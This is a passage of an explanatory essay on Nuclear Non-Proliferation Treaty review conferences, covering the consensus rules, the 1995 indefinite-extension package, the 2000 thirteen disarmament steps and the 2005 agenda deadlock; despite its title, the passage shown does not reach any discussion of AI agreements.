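# Why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences failed in 2005, 2015 and 2022, and what that means for reviewing an AI agreement

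## How the treaty is reviewed and what consensus requires

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Roughly every five years the parties hold a four-week review conference, where they assess how the treaty is working and try to adopt a final document that no party opposes. They have held eleven of these conferences since 1975 and adopted such a document at four. The last three, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without one.

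### The bargain and the two clauses that reopen it

The treaty recognises only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China ("the five") as nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, as printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Text* (2010), each of them promises not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states, which give up nuclear weapons for good under Article II and accept safeguards on their nuclear activities under Article III. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of their nuclear material and sends inspectors to check that nobody is diverting it to weapons.

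The non-nuclear states get looser terms in return. Article IV confirms every party's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as it keeps to Articles I and II. Under Article VI, each party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper for the UN's disarmament office, reprints the text. Its only hint of timing is the phrase "at an early date", which applies to ending the arms race. It sets no deadline for disarmament and specifies no number of warheads.

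Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official who attended NPT meetings from 1987 to 2019, traces the review clause to this imbalance in *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* (2021). The non-nuclear-weapon states had to accept inspections within a fixed period, while the five nuclear-weapon states had made an open-ended promise. The more technologically advanced states without weapons wanted a regular way to check whether the five were keeping that promise. The two sides have never agreed on what the reviews are for. *The 1985 NPT Review Conference* (1986), a formerly top-secret CIA memorandum, records their positions that year. Developing countries held that they had kept their side of the treaty and the five had not. The five stressed that the treaty improved everybody's security, admitted that arms control had made little progress, and denied bad faith.

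Article VIII(3) provides for review of the treaty. It required only one conference, in Geneva, five years after entry into force. After that, a majority of parties could request another at five-year intervals, which they always did until 1995, when they made the five-yearly conference a standing rule. The article contains nothing about what a conference should produce. Hartwell and Spilman (2026), in *The False Binary*, a brief for the British think tank BASIC, stress this point because it means that the consensus final document, by which nearly everyone judges a conference, is a custom of the parties, not a requirement of the treaty.

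The other clause, Article X(2), required the parties to decide, 25 years after the treaty entered into force, whether it would continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. The decision needed a majority of all parties. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland were among the states that supported this clause, according to Rauf in *The 2015 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*. They could have built nuclear weapons, and before committing permanently they wanted to see whether disarmament and nuclear trade would follow.

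### How a conference works

Before each conference, a preparatory committee of all parties meets for about two weeks a year for three years, nowadays in Vienna, then Geneva, then New York. Before 1995 it handled only procedure. Since then it has also discussed substance, and in 2000 the parties asked its third session to try to agree on recommendations for the conference. No preparatory committee has ever agreed on recommendations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*.

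Conference posts are divided among political groups. The largest is the Non-Aligned Movement, about 120 mostly developing states that negotiate jointly, and the conference president traditionally comes from it. The Western group also includes Japan and Australia, and the Eastern European group includes Russia. China belongs to none of them.

The conference opens with three to five days of general debate, in which foreign ministers or senior officials read out national positions, as the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation describes in a 2023 guide to the review process. Delegates then split into three main committees:

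- Main Committee I takes disarmament, along with security assurances, the promises by nuclear-armed states not to use their weapons against states that have none.
- Main Committee II takes safeguards and regional questions, including nuclear-weapon-free zones and the Middle East.
- Main Committee III takes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and whatever is left over, such as the rules on leaving the treaty.

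Review conferences had only two main committees until 1985. The CIA's analysts thought the third had helped that year's conference, because more countries had a stake in the outcome and delegates didn't want to lose one committee's results over a dispute in another. Since 2000 each committee has set up a subsidiary body, a smaller forum for one contested subject, and according to Rauf most of the bargaining over future commitments happens there.

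Two other committees have limited roles. The General Committee helps the president run the conference. Its forty members are the president, 34 vice-presidents and the committee chairs. The Drafting Committee has members from the same forty states and edits texts without changing their substance. If the main committees cannot agree on reports, the Drafting Committee has nothing to edit, and the president has to write a final document, usually in the last days.

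### What the rules provide

Each conference adopts its own rules of procedure, but the text has changed little. The draft for 2026 appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Under rule 28, delegates are to make every effort to settle matters of substance by consensus, and they may not vote until they have exhausted those efforts. If a matter still comes up for a vote, the president must postpone the vote for 48 hours and use the time to seek general agreement. If that fails, the conference votes, and a text passes with the support of two-thirds of the representatives present and voting, provided that those in favour are also a majority of all the states taking part.

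The rules allow a vote, and no state has a legal veto, not even one of the five nuclear-weapon states. Abstentions do not count as votes, which is why the second condition matters. If 150 states are taking part, a text with 100 in favour, 40 against and 10 abstaining would pass. A text with 70 in favour, 20 against and 60 abstaining would win more than two-thirds of the votes cast but fail, because 70 is short of the 76 needed for a majority of the 150.

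Potter (2005), in *The 2005 NPT Review Conference*, counted 116 parties in the Non-Aligned Movement when the treaty had 188 parties in total. A two-thirds majority was 126, so if the movement had voted together with ten other states, it could have adopted a text calling for more disarmament over the objections of all five nuclear-weapon states.

No review conference has ever adopted a final document by vote. Ebo and Prizeman give the main reason, which is that most parties think such a document would be politically weak. This is hard to dispute for Article VI, which covers disarmament, because only the five nuclear-weapon states can dismantle their own weapons. Final documents are also not treaties, and most parties, especially the five, regard them as political commitments without legal force. If a conference outvoted the United States or Russia on disarmament, the document would call for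 action from a government that had just rejected it.

The rule is also hard to use. Nobody has defined what it means to exhaust all efforts, so the judgement falls to the president, whose job is to find agreement and who has little to gain from declaring it impossible. In 2015 delegates received a complete draft only on the final day, and in 2022 the objection that blocked the text also came on the final day, so a 48-hour wait would have required extending the conference in either year.

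A review conference came closest to a vote in 1985. Mexico's ambassador, Alfonso García Robles, wanted the conference to call for a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, which the United States and Britain opposed, and he threatened to demand a vote. Fifty-eight votes would have been enough if all 86 parties attending had voted. According to the CIA memorandum, his supporters were never quite sure they had the numbers, and other delegates were already manoeuvring to stop a vote. Moscow let the non-aligned states know that it would back Mexico if consensus proved impossible. William Epstein, however, wrote in a bulletin of the group Science for Peace that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a vote out of solidarity with Washington on non-proliferation. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, since the CIA's analysts also described Moscow as passive on voting and keen on a successful conference.

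The delegates eventually agreed on a final declaration that regretted the lack of a test ban but added the phrase "except for certain states", and everybody knew which states those were. The analysts were relieved that the delegates had avoided a vote, mainly because it would have set a precedent for later conferences. The only vote they recorded that year was on a procedural motion, and they considered even that a worrying sign.

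The rules do not define consensus, but by long practice it means that no party formally objects. This is less demanding than unanimity, because a government can dislike half of a text, put its reservations on record and still let the text through. Ebo and Prizeman describe how, at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, states sometimes leave the objecting to the one delegation willing to do it, so that opposition looks more isolated than it is. The same can happen at a review conference. A text can also fail without any objection if the president concludes that one is coming. After the 2026 conference, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, told reporters that "no one blocked consensus", according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

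### The record from 1975 to 2026

The table follows Hartwell and Spilman's account up to 2022 and UN Geneva (2026) for the outcome of the eleventh conference. A purely procedural report does not count as a final document.

| Year | Consensus final document | What the conference produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Short declaration, with states' own interpretations attached |
| 1980 | No | No declaration |
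| 1985 | Yes | Declaration that records the split over a test ban |
| 1990 | No | No declaration |
| 1995 | No | Three decisions and a resolution, without an agreed review |
| 2000 | Yes | Agreed review and thirteen disarmament steps |
| 2005 | No | Technical report |
| 2010 | Yes | Agreed 64-point action plan; the review was the president's own |
| 2015 | No | Procedural report |
| 2022 | No | Procedural decisions, including a working group on the review process |
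| 2026 | No | No declaration |

Both early failures were over disarmament. In 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the non-nuclear-weapon states wanted the conference to find that the five nuclear-weapon states had not met their obligations under Article VI, and the five would not agree. In 1990 the argument narrowed to the test ban. A compromise text had wide support until the United States insisted on adding that negotiations should be "step-by-step", which the non-aligned states, led by Mexico, refused to accept.

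The "yes" entries in the table cover different kinds of agreement. UNIDIR, in *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, counts only the 2000 document as a full consensus, covering both the past five years and the next five. In 1975 and 1985, parties let a text through by writing their disagreements into it or attaching them to it, and one scholar called the 1985 result a "bogus consensus". In 2010 they agreed on what to do next but not on an account of the past five years, which the president issued on his own authority. Delegates now aim for full consensus on both periods, which the parties have reached once in eleven attempts.

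### The 1995 package

The most consequential review conference ended without an agreed final declaration. It opened in New York on 17 April 1995, mainly to decide, under Article X(2), how long the treaty should last. Legally, a majority of the parties was enough. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, reported that observers beforehand thought there was a bare majority for indefinite extension. Hardly anyone wanted to rely on it. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted a decision by consensus, and even the Western governments that thought a majority sufficient wanted the largest one they could get, because a treaty with limited means of verification depends heavily on its standing.

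The states that wanted a permanent treaty therefore had to make concessions to win wider support. Indefinite extension was the top priority of the five nuclear-weapon states, which gave the non-nuclear-weapon states, especially the Non-Aligned Movement, bargaining power. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* describes how Indonesia, South Africa and others insisted on linking the parts of the deal. On 11 May the conference adopted all of them without a vote.

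Decision 1 strengthened the review process by having preparatory committees discuss substance and review conferences look forward as well as back. Decision 2 set out principles and objectives for non-proliferation and disarmament, against which parties could measure later conduct. Decision 3 extended the treaty indefinitely. It recorded that a majority for indefinite extension existed and that the treaty would therefore continue, so a government with doubts could accept the extension without voting for it, as long as it did not dispute that the majority existed.

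The fourth element was the Resolution on the Middle East. It called on all states in the region to join the treaty and to take practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The state that mattered most was Israel, which has never joined. Fourteen Arab states had drafted a stronger text, but the conference adopted one from the United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's three depositaries (the governments that hold its official papers). Arab governments have held those three responsible for it ever since.

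The conference did not produce a review, because extending the treaty had taken up most of the time and the parties disagreed too much about disarmament to agree on an account of the previous five years.

The 1995 exchange was uneven, and this became clearer later. The treaty's extension was immediate and permanent, while the non-nuclear-weapon states received promises. After May 1995 they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if those promises went unmet. Diplomats spoke of "permanence with accountability", and the review conferences would have to provide the accountability. When the parties met in 2026, they were still required, under the agenda item on reviewing the treaty, to take into account the 1995 decisions and resolution and what they had agreed in 2000 and 2010.

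## How the 2000 conference agreed on thirteen disarmament steps

The first review conference after the 1995 bargain opened in New York on 24 April 2000, and few people expected it to agree on much. Three days earlier, US delegation leader Norman Wulf had called a consensus document a "hope", as Rice reported in *NPT Review Conference Finds Consensus, Issues Document* (2000). After four weeks, the parties adopted a full review of the treaty and thirteen steps towards nuclear disarmament.

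### Why few expected agreement

The preparatory meetings had gone badly. At the 1998 session the United States opposed Egypt's demand for official background papers on the 1995 Middle East resolution, and the session failed. Johnson, who followed all four weeks of the conference for the Acronym Institute, reports in *The 2000 NPT Review Conference* (2000) that the parties settled an agenda and draft rules in 1999 but could not agree on any recommendations. South Africa then gave up its nomination for the presidency, and the post went to Abdallah Baali of Algeria, whom specialists considered inexperienced.

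Events outside the meetings were worse. India and Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty, tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and which the United States had signed in 1996. The United States was also planning a national missile defence, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 did not allow. In that treaty the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to keep their defences against each other's long-range missiles very small, so that neither would need more warheads to overcome them. Russia and China objected to the American plans, and Potter recalls great concern that their reaction would cause the conference to fail.

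Johnson thinks the pessimism helped, because even the five nuclear-weapon states feared that an open failure would discredit the treaty and help India and Pakistan. Potter also credits the sense of threat with making delegations flexible. Both wrote after the conference had succeeded, which made the fear look useful, so this is an informed impression that is hard to test.

Over the weekend before the opening, Baali won agreement to set up two subsidiary bodies, which the United States, France and Russia had opposed at the preparatory meetings. Clive Pearson of New Zealand chaired the body on practical disarmament steps, and Christopher Westdal of Canada chaired the one on regional issues.

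### The five's joint statement

A week into the conference, the five nuclear-weapon states issued a joint statement of 23 paragraphs. On missile defence, their ambassadors looked forward to START III, a planned US–Russian treaty on long-range weapons, "while preserving and strengthening" the ABM Treaty (de La Fortelle, Sha and colleagues, *Letter dated 1 May 2000*, 2000). Johnson noted in a briefing the same day, *Equivocal Commitments* (2000), that each government could read those words in its own way. The United States wanted to amend the treaty to permit a limited defence and could call that strengthening, while a government that opposed any change could point to "preserving".

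The statement cut short the discussion of missile defence and, in Potter's view, removed the issue from the negotiations. China's Hu Xiaodi still complained at the closing session that the final document had ignored one country's missile defence plans, according to the 2000 NPT Review Conference's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2000).

China had also won a concession in return for joining the statement. The other four wanted the Conference on Disarmament to start unconditional negotiations on the long-discussed fissile material cut-off treaty, which would stop the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. China wanted the talks only as part of a wider programme of work that would also cover outer space and nuclear disarmament. After days of bargaining the four accepted the link to a programme of work, which made it harder for anyone else at the conference to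 remove it.

The 1998 preparatory session failed even though the five nuclear-weapon states issued a joint statement there, which the Acronym Institute reprinted as *A Statement by the Delegations of China, France, the Russian Federation* (1998). Their 2000 statement did little for the states that wanted disarmament. The five repeated their "unequivocal commitment to the ultimate goals" of eliminating nuclear weapons and of general and complete disarmament, which covers conventional arms as well. RFE/RL (2000) reported the next day that non-nuclear states and arms control groups had criticised the five for offering no timetable or specific steps.

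### The New Agenda Coalition's negotiation with the five

The New Agenda Coalition had formed in June 1998, after the failed preparatory session and the South Asian tests. Its seven members were Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden, which cut across the usual political groups. It asked the five for an "unequivocal undertaking" to accomplish the total elimination of their arsenals, and for accelerated negotiations between 2000 and 2005. The first demand went further than the five's own statement, in which they had promised only to keep elimination as an ultimate goal and had tied it to worldwide disarmament of every kind.

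By the end of the third week Pearson's subsidiary body and the main committee on disarmament had both reached deadlock. On Saturday 13 May the coalition and the five began to meet privately, with Steffen Kongstad of Norway as moderator. Johnson heard that the United States had proposed the talks, though participants disagreed about who had approached whom. By the following Wednesday the twelve had largely agreed on the test ban and on US–Russian arms reductions, and had watered down several other paragraphs. Four disputes remained:

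- France and Russia would not accept the unequivocal undertaking, although Britain, China and the United States were ready to accept a softened version.
- Russia did not want to address tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons unless the text mentioned "strategic stability", a phrase the coalition distrusted as a catch-all.
- China wanted to delete a call for transparency, or to pair it with a promise by all five never to use nuclear weapons first.
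- France disliked a commitment to bring all five into the disarmament process.

Germany and Japan, both American allies, were angry that the five had left them out of the bargaining with the coalition. Belgium's ambassador complained that all the parties risked becoming hostage to the failure of twelve. Baali used this pressure to make the twelve circulate their unfinished draft, and they knew they would have to explain any failure to the whole conference.

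On Thursday 18 May Mexico's Antonio de Icaza told a meeting of more than fifty delegations that the coalition could concede nothing more. Russia had arrived at the conference to applause, having just ratified the test ban and START II, an earlier US–Russian treaty, and it did not want to be blamed for a collapse. It accepted the draft, although a typing error had removed the reference to strategic stability that the twelve had agreed to add at its request. France followed, and China held out for another day.

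The coalition got the undertaking it had sought but not the accelerated negotiations, which do not appear in the 2000 NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2000). It had, however, negotiated directly with all five nuclear-weapon states, which the much larger Non-Aligned Movement had not. Johnson attributes this to the coalition's mixed membership and its willingness to ask for things the five might accept.

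### The last night and the paragraph on Iraq

Delegates settled the disarmament text by late morning on the final Friday, but a dispute over the Middle East then nearly caused the conference to fail. Egypt and the other Arab states wanted the document to name Israel as the only state in the region outside the treaty. The United States agreed, on condition that a parallel paragraph named Iraq for breaking the treaty's rules. Iraq replied that it was complying with its safeguards agreement, and Russia and China doubted that anyone could show that Iraq was currently breaking the rules.

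The United States had forbidden its delegates to meet the Iraqis, so Westdal carried drafts between two rooms. At 11.50 p.m. on Friday 19 May Baali stopped the clock. By about two in the morning some delegations wanted him to declare failure. Others suggested adopting the document without Iraq's agreement, either by "consensus minus one" or by a vote, which many feared would undo the rest of the package and set a precedent. Some asked the five nuclear-weapon states to issue the disarmament text as their own statement if the conference failed. France, Russia and China refused, because they had accepted the text only as part of a wider balance.

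Baali suspended the session at 5 a.m. and resumed it later that morning. According to the conference's summary record, Westdal announced an agreement just after 3 p.m. on Saturday 20 May, and the conference adopted the document before the session closed at 6.30 p.m. In the agreed paragraph, the parties noted that the IAEA had been unable "to provide any assurance of Iraq's compliance" since inspections under a Security Council resolution stopped in December 1998. They added that IAEA inspectors had verified Iraq's safeguarded nuclear material in January 2000. The document named Iraq, as the United States had wanted, but did not find it in breach. Iraq's delegate recorded reservations and accused the United States of trying to sabotage the conference, but he did not oppose adoption.

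Johnson saw a lasting problem in insisting on consensus, because it lets a state accused of cheating soften or block the criticism. In the rush to finish before any government could change its mind, delegates also deleted several disputed paragraphs on safeguards and export controls that European and other Western states had wanted.

### What the thirteen steps contained

According to *An Unequivocal Success?* (Rauf, 2000), the final document ran to more than 150 paragraphs. The thirteen steps form a single paragraph of the part on Article VI. The last column of the table shows whether a government without nuclear weapons could have confirmed from public facts, five years later, that the step had been carried out.

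| Steps | What the parties agreed | Could others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Bring the test ban treaty into force early; no test explosions until then | Yes. Ratifications are public, and explosions are hard to hide |
| 3, 4 | Start cut-off talks at the Conference on Disarmament, aiming to finish within five years; set up a body there on nuclear disarmament | Yes |
| 7, 8 | Bring START II into force, conclude START III, preserve and strengthen the ABM Treaty; complete a US–Russian–IAEA project on verifying surplus weapon material | Mostly, though nobody had defined "strengthen" |
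| 9 | The five to cut arsenals unilaterally, be more open, reduce tactical weapons, lower readiness, rely less on nuclear weapons and all join the process "as soon as appropriate" | Mostly not. There was no baseline, number or date |
| 10 | The five to put surplus weapon material under international verification | Partly. Each government decides what is surplus |
| 12 | All parties to report regularly on Article VI | Yes, but only whether a report exists; there was no set format |
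| 5, 6, 11, 13 | Make disarmament irreversible; the unequivocal undertaking; general and complete disarmament as the ultimate objective; develop better verification | No |

The test ban treaty was the best benchmark among the thirteen steps because anyone could count ratifications. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. At the time of the conference, 28 had ratified and 16 had not, including the United States and China. Non-nuclear states could therefore check at the next conference whether those two had ratified. The treaty was a weaker measure of the five nuclear-weapon states' collective effort, because India and Pakistan were also among the 16 and could hold it up by themselves. The step also had no deadline.

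The cut-off was the only step with a timeframe. However, the parties merely urged the Conference on Disarmament to agree on a programme of work that included the talks, which preserved China's link. Because that body works by consensus, any member could block the talks and keep the five-year period from starting. Hu told the closing session that an "artificial timeframe" would be unreasonable and impracticable.

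Step 7 tied the conference's credibility to the ABM Treaty, and the two governments bound by that treaty already disagreed about what it permitted. The step's language on the treaty came almost verbatim from the joint statement, and no member of the New Agenda Coalition liked it much.

The unequivocal undertaking in step 6 was the strongest commitment in principle and the hardest to measure. Article VI requires governments to negotiate in good faith, which they can do for decades without result, though the International Court of Justice had advised unanimously in 1996 that the duty included bringing the negotiations to a conclusion. In step 6 the five nuclear-weapon states undertook "to accomplish the total elimination of their nuclear arsenals". General and complete disarmament moved to step 11, so it no longer looked like a condition for eliminating nuclear weapons. The five did not accept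 a date or any intermediate number of warheads.

### Whether the steps are binding

Governments interpreted the result differently from the start. Johnson reports that on the Sunday after the conference, Britain's defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, told the BBC that there was no specific timetable and that progress depended on every other nuclear-weapon state agreeing to the same. The next day his colleague Peter Hain told Parliament that the five nuclear-weapon states "will take" the steps (Hansard 2000).

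Those who regard the steps as political rather than legal commitments can cite the text. The parties "agreed on" practical steps, most of them phrased as aims or principles, and no party ratified the document as it would a treaty. Step 1 called for ratifying the test-ban treaty "in accordance with constitutional processes", which in the United States required the consent of a Senate that had just rejected it. American negotiators could promise their government's support but not ratification. On this view, a later government may have a political duty to honour the steps, or at least to explain why it won't, but it breaks no law by dropping them. Even de Icaza, speaking for the New Agenda Coalition at the closing session, called the undertaking by the five nuclear-weapon states an "important political step".

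The opposing argument starts from Article VI, which is binding. The parties adopted the steps as the means to implement that article. Under the general law of treaties, a later agreement among all the parties can count as evidence of what a treaty means. De Icaza made a version of this argument in the same speech, saying that the conference had made explicit what had always been implicit. If so, step 6 describes a duty the five already had, and a change of government cannot remove it. Supporters of a later resolution, reproduced by the Disarmament & Security Centre, similarly declared that the treaty's disarmament undertakings "have been given" and that carrying them out "remains imperative".

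The second argument is strong for step 6 but much weaker beyond it. It is difficult to see how a paragraph adopted in New York could oblige the United States to stay in the ABM Treaty, which had its own withdrawal clause, or oblige the Senate to approve the test ban. The Acronym Institute judged the outcome "more than just declaratory, but less than a binding timetable", a description that fits most of the thirteen steps.

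By 2005 the Bush administration had rejected some of the steps. A European official told Arms Control Today (*Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Meeting Sputters*) that states that no longer accepted all of the 2000 document were undermining the value of any final document.

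## Why the 2005 conference spent most of its time on its agenda

When the parties met again in New York on 2 May 2005, they had no agenda. They did not adopt one until 11 May, and they needed another week to agree which bodies would discuss what. That left about five working days for negotiations. The parties argued over the agenda because its wording affected whether the non-nuclear-weapon states could hold the five nuclear-weapon states to what they had promised in 2000. The conference closed on 27 May with a technical report that listed participants, officials and documents.

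### What had changed since 2000

Several of the thirteen disarmament steps had stalled or been abandoned by then. The steps had called for preserving and strengthening the ABM Treaty, but President George W. Bush, who took office in 2001, had withdrawn the United States from it. His administration also opposed the test ban. Of the 44 states that had to ratify the ban before it could take effect, 33 had done so, up from 28 in 2000, but the United States and China had not (Johnson 2005, *Politics and Protection*). China told the conference that it was working on ratification, much as it had in 2000. Talks on ending the production of weapons material had still not begun, and in July 2004 the United States announced that it would support only a treaty without verification.

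At the 2004 preparatory meeting, American officials complained that other parties barely acknowledged their "enormous positive strides" in cutting nuclear forces, as Simpson and Nielsen reported in *Fiddling While Rome Burns?* (2004). They also thought the real crisis was states breaking the treaty's rules, and that the parties were worrying about the wrong thing.

North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but a 1994 agreement with the United States kept it in. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and later claimed to have nuclear weapons. Also in 2003, the IAEA concluded that Iran had pursued clandestine nuclear activities, which Washington called evidence of a weapons programme. Iran said its work was peaceful, and in November 2004 it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for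 bombs. Libya gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme that had relied on the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

The parties could not agree whether North Korea was still a member. Duarte, the Brazilian ambassador who presided over the conference, avoided a debate on its status by having the UN secretariat hold the country's nameplate, as at the 2003 preparatory meeting.

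A year before the conference, Simpson and Nielsen traced the coming fight to a difference in what governments feared. The United States and its allies most feared that more states would get nuclear weapons. Most members of the Non-Aligned Movement worried more about the arsenals that already existed. They believed they had accepted a permanent treaty in 1995 in return for disarmament promises that would build up from one conference to the next, so they should let nobody weaken the promises of 2000, even if that meant no agreement on anything else. Several governments acted on that position in 2005.

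### How the United States blocked an agenda in 2004

The dispute was over agenda item 16, "Review of the operation of the Treaty". Its opening sentence sets out what the parties will judge the past five years against. The item also divides the treaty's subjects among the three main committees, which cannot start work until the conference adopts the item.

The preparatory committee normally agrees on a draft agenda before the conference. At its last session, from 26 April to 7 May 2004, most delegates expected to reuse the 2000 agenda and add a reference to what the parties had agreed in 2000, but the United States refused. Simpson and Nielsen explain that it wanted to lower the standing of the 2000 final document relative to the 1995 decisions and the treaty itself. France had a separate objection to the 2000 text, over whether nuclear disarmament depended on general and complete disarmament.

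The United States would accept a reference to past agreements only if the text also explicitly mentioned later developments, by which it mainly meant non-compliance, and Iran objected to that. The chairman, Sudjadnan Parnohadiningrat of Indonesia, proposed listing by date every conference with an agreed outcome: 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2000. The United States rejected that too. The session ended at about 8 p.m. on the last Friday, after two hours without interpreters. Delegates had agreed on dates, rules, a president and a budget, but not on an agenda. For the first time since 1975, a review conference would also meet without official background papers.

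The American government no longer accepted what its predecessor had agreed in 2000, so the dispute went beyond wording. Because no legislature had ratified the thirteen steps, a new administration could drop them without any formal act. But it still had to explain itself to the other parties every five years, and an agenda that left out the year 2000 would have spared it much of that. In Potter's reading, the United States wanted stronger non-proliferation rules but would not pursue them if it had to admit, or even imply, that disarmament promises by earlier administrations still bound it. The other four nuclear-weapon states had also discounted some of the thirteen steps, according to Arms Control Today.

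### Egypt's amendment and the asterisk

Duarte spent the next year travelling between capitals, looking for an agenda that governments would accept. He later told du Preez, in *Keeping the NPT Together*, that he had been "reasonably pessimistic" throughout. He arrived in New York two and a half weeks early but still opened the conference without an agreed agenda.

Shortly before the opening, the United States accepted the list of four dates that it had rejected in 2004. Egypt now refused it, insisting that the agenda single out 1995 and 2000. Both years mattered to Egypt because the 1995 package contained the Middle East resolution and Egypt, as a member of the New Agenda Coalition, had helped negotiate the thirteen steps of 2000. The refusal worked against Egypt, since the list was the only proposal that both included 2000 and had American consent, and the next draft contained no dates.

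By the end of the first week Duarte believed he had a deal. The agenda would mention no earlier conference, and he would add a 32-word statement that the review would take place "in the light of the decisions and the resolution of previous Conferences" and that any party could raise any issue. On Friday 6 May he put the package to the conference, and Egypt objected. *Divisions Foil NPT Review Conference* (Arms Control Today, 2005) reported that Egypt wanted to replace "in light of" with "taking into account" and to add the word "outcomes" next to "decisions" and "resolution".

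The word "outcomes" mattered because the parties had labelled their earlier texts differently. The 1995 texts were three numbered decisions and a resolution, while the 2000 text was a "Final Document". A government that wanted to disregard the thirteen steps could therefore argue that "the decisions and the resolution" meant only those of 1995. Johnson, in *Decisions, resolution and outcomes* (2005), found that several delegations feared this. Others thought that adopting a document by consensus was plainly a decision and wanted to get on with the work.

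Western diplomats accused Egypt of acting as a front for Iran. Johnson, writing on 9 May during the deadlock, thought this too simple, because Egypt was as worried about Iran's nuclear programme as anyone in the region. A significant number of delegates, many of them non-aligned, told her privately that they supported Egypt but would not say so in public, and some alluded to American pressure and "chequebook diplomacy". She named none of them, so nobody can tell how many there were. Their public silence made Egypt look like a lone spoiler.

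Duarte suspended the meeting and went back to private talks for several days. Putting the amendment to the whole conference would have forced the United States to explain in public why it objected to the word "outcomes". On Wednesday 11 May the conference adopted the agenda with its wording unchanged and an asterisk beside item 16 that pointed to the president's statement. Malaysia then read a statement for the Non-Aligned Movement that placed the review in the framework of earlier decisions, including "the decision of the 2000 Review Conference to adopt by consensus its Final Document". Under that wording, the 2000 document was also a decision and so fell within what the president had promised to consider.

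The movement believed that the asterisk covered both statements. As long as nobody asked what it covered, every delegation could live with it.

### Security assurances and the missing second week

The conference had planned to start its committees on 4 May, alongside the opening speeches. It now had an agenda but still no agreement on the subsidiary bodies. Potter recalls that about a dozen leading representatives discussed the conference at a working dinner in Geneva less than three months earlier. Many of them called the question of subsidiary bodies a "silly one". Few of the representatives had ever attended a review conference.

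The main obstacle was security assurances. In 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states had each declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty. All but one attached conditions, and the declarations were political statements that a later government could change. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted to replace them with an unconditional, legally binding promise, arguing that states that had given up the option of nuclear weapons deserved protection until disarmament was complete. South Africa had drafted a more modest version with conditions.

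Most of the five answered that they would give such promises only through treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, and that most non-nuclear-weapon states could get them that way. The United States went further, arguing in a 2004 paper that broader assurances were becoming less relevant compared with the danger from terrorists and from states that violated the treaty. Washington also disliked the subject's history. In the 2000 final document, the parties had asked the preparatory committee to make recommendations on legally binding assurances, so agreeing to discuss them meant carrying out part of the document that the United States had just kept out of the agenda.

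The Non-Aligned Movement at first wanted separate bodies for disarmament steps and security assurances, but under pressure from Duarte it accepted a single body for both. The United States then objected to any mention of security assurances in that body's title or mandate, which frustrated several of its allies. Delegates had a smaller dispute over whether the regional body should cover regional issues in general or only the 1995 Middle East resolution, as UNIDIR's *2005 NPT RevCon fails to agree on a consensus document* records.

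They settled all this on 18 May. One body would cover disarmament and security assurances, another regional issues, and a third withdrawal from the treaty. Duarte later counted the first body among the conference's few gains, because it formally put security assurances on the disarmament committee's list of subjects for the first time.

The committees started on Thursday 19 May and had to report two days before the conference ended, which gave them five working days.

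### What stopped each committee

Only the disarmament committee sent anything forward. Its chair was Sudjadnan, who had also chaired the 2004 session, and Tim Caughley of New Zealand led its subsidiary body. Caughley's draft built on the decisions of 1995 and 2000 with fairly mild calls for further cuts in nuclear weapons. According to Johnson, the United States marked almost the whole text for deletion and rejected outright a separate seven-paragraph draft on security assurances. Sudjadnan attached the papers to his report with a note that they did not fully reflect the views of all the parties. Duarte did no further work on them because they had so many square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed.

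The safeguards committee's main report was bland enough to pass, but the paper from its regional body was disputed. In a long paragraph on Iran, the drafters set out the IAEA's findings and urged Iran to keep enrichment suspended and ratify the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Iran replied that it was cooperating with the IAEA and should not be singled out, and it wanted the entire paragraph removed. Another paragraph went beyond the usual appeal to Israel to join the treaty and raised the idea of denying it nuclear technology. The United States and some other Western governments opposed that. Diplomats from five countries also worked on a paragraph about North Korea but never circulated it.

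All of this was still in brackets, so the safeguards committee could have forwarded it as a record of disagreement, as the disarmament committee did. Iran and Egypt refused, insisting that only consensus texts could go to the Drafting Committee, so the safeguards committee sent nothing.

The third committee dealt with nuclear energy and withdrawal, and it came closest to agreement. Many governments wanted to deter states from building up nuclear technology as treaty members and then leaving, as North Korea had done. The European Union and the United States both had detailed positions on this. The body on withdrawal, led by Alfredo Labbé of Chile, aimed only to clarify how the parties understood the existing withdrawal clause. Egypt blocked Labbé's text when the committee did not take up Egypt's late paper on bringing the remaining states into the treaty. Egypt reportedly argued that delegates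 had not properly discussed a revised draft.

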